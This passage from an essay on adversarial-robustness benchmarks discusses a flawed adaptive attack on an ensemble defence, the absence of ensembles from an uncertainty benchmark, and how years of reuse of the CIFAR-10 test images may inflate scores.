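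A dispute over an ensemble shows how hard such defences are to test. The ensemble is unusual because it combines predictions from many layers of one network, which receives the image at several resolutions. Another team reported that an adaptive attack had reduced its robust accuracy almost to zero. Fort, who had helped design the defence, found that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's change to the image relative to the previous round's output, rather than to the original image. A change meant to stay within 8/255 could therefore reach 160/255. The other team acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, but he used a stronger version of the defence, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

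Leaving out ordinary ensembles is a more serious gap in a benchmark of uncertainty. Rabanser and Papernot found that averaging the predictions of several networks improved the ranking of errors, but none of the seven methods in the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues is an ensemble. A user who can train and run several networks may therefore gain more from averaging their predictions than from switching to the objective that scored best, but the benchmark can't test this.

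Filling this gap takes no extra training, because a design with three seeds already has three networks for every method and condition, and the evaluator can average their predictions. The attack has to target the average, so testing the ensemble takes about as much compute as testing its three members separately. The result should go in its own table, because the ensemble needs three times as much compute for every prediction as a single network.

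Bayesian methods, which average predictions over several random draws of the weights, can be included in the same table if the evaluator fixes the draws in advance. This makes the network deterministic, but the attacker also knows which draws it uses.

### Years of testing on the same images

Researchers have compared methods on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years. Even if nobody trains on these images, people keep and publish the ideas that score well on them, and some of those ideas scored well by chance.

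For a rough estimate of how large this effect could be, suppose many variants have the same true robust accuracy, and that exactly one of any two is right on 18% of the 10,000 test images. (The snapshots from the CutMix run by Rebuffi and colleagues differed by at least that much.) The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.18/10{,}000}$, or 0.42 points, and each score has its own random error of about 0.3 points. The best of 20 variants would look about 0.6 points better than average, and the best of 1,000 about 1.0 point better. More training seeds don't remove this error, because every seed is evaluated on the same test images.

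Selection could therefore determine which of two closely matched methods ranks higher, or produce much of a lead like the 1.3 points between TRADES and AT. It can't explain the rise from 44.0% for the original AT network to 73.7% for the current leader.

The most direct evidence concerns clean accuracy. Spratling cites Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped on the new images, more likely because they were slightly harder than because years of selection had overfitted models to the old ones. Such overfitting should have shrunk the newest models' lead, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and their lead tended to grow. Recht and colleagues didn't measure robust accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence about adversarial benchmarks.

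The evidence that methods can fit a particular test is clearer for corruptions. Patch Gaussian lost its lead on the new corruptions introduced by Mintun and colleagues. But the likely cause is overlap between the augmentation and the original test, which would mislead readers even if only one team had used that test.

Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may also already overfit to the AT and TRADES networks that everyone tests them on, and that new defences may adapt to AutoAttack. They also invite attacks from outside teams, because new test images wouldn't solve either problem.

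Setting aside validation images keeps a benchmark team from adding to overfitting on the test set, but other researchers developed many of the compared methods while looking at test scores. Running the leading methods on newly collected images would be a useful check, but it needs a large set. With 2,000 new images and the same 18% disagreement, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of almost one point. A test of that size could detect a large drop but could not confirm a lead of 1.3 points.
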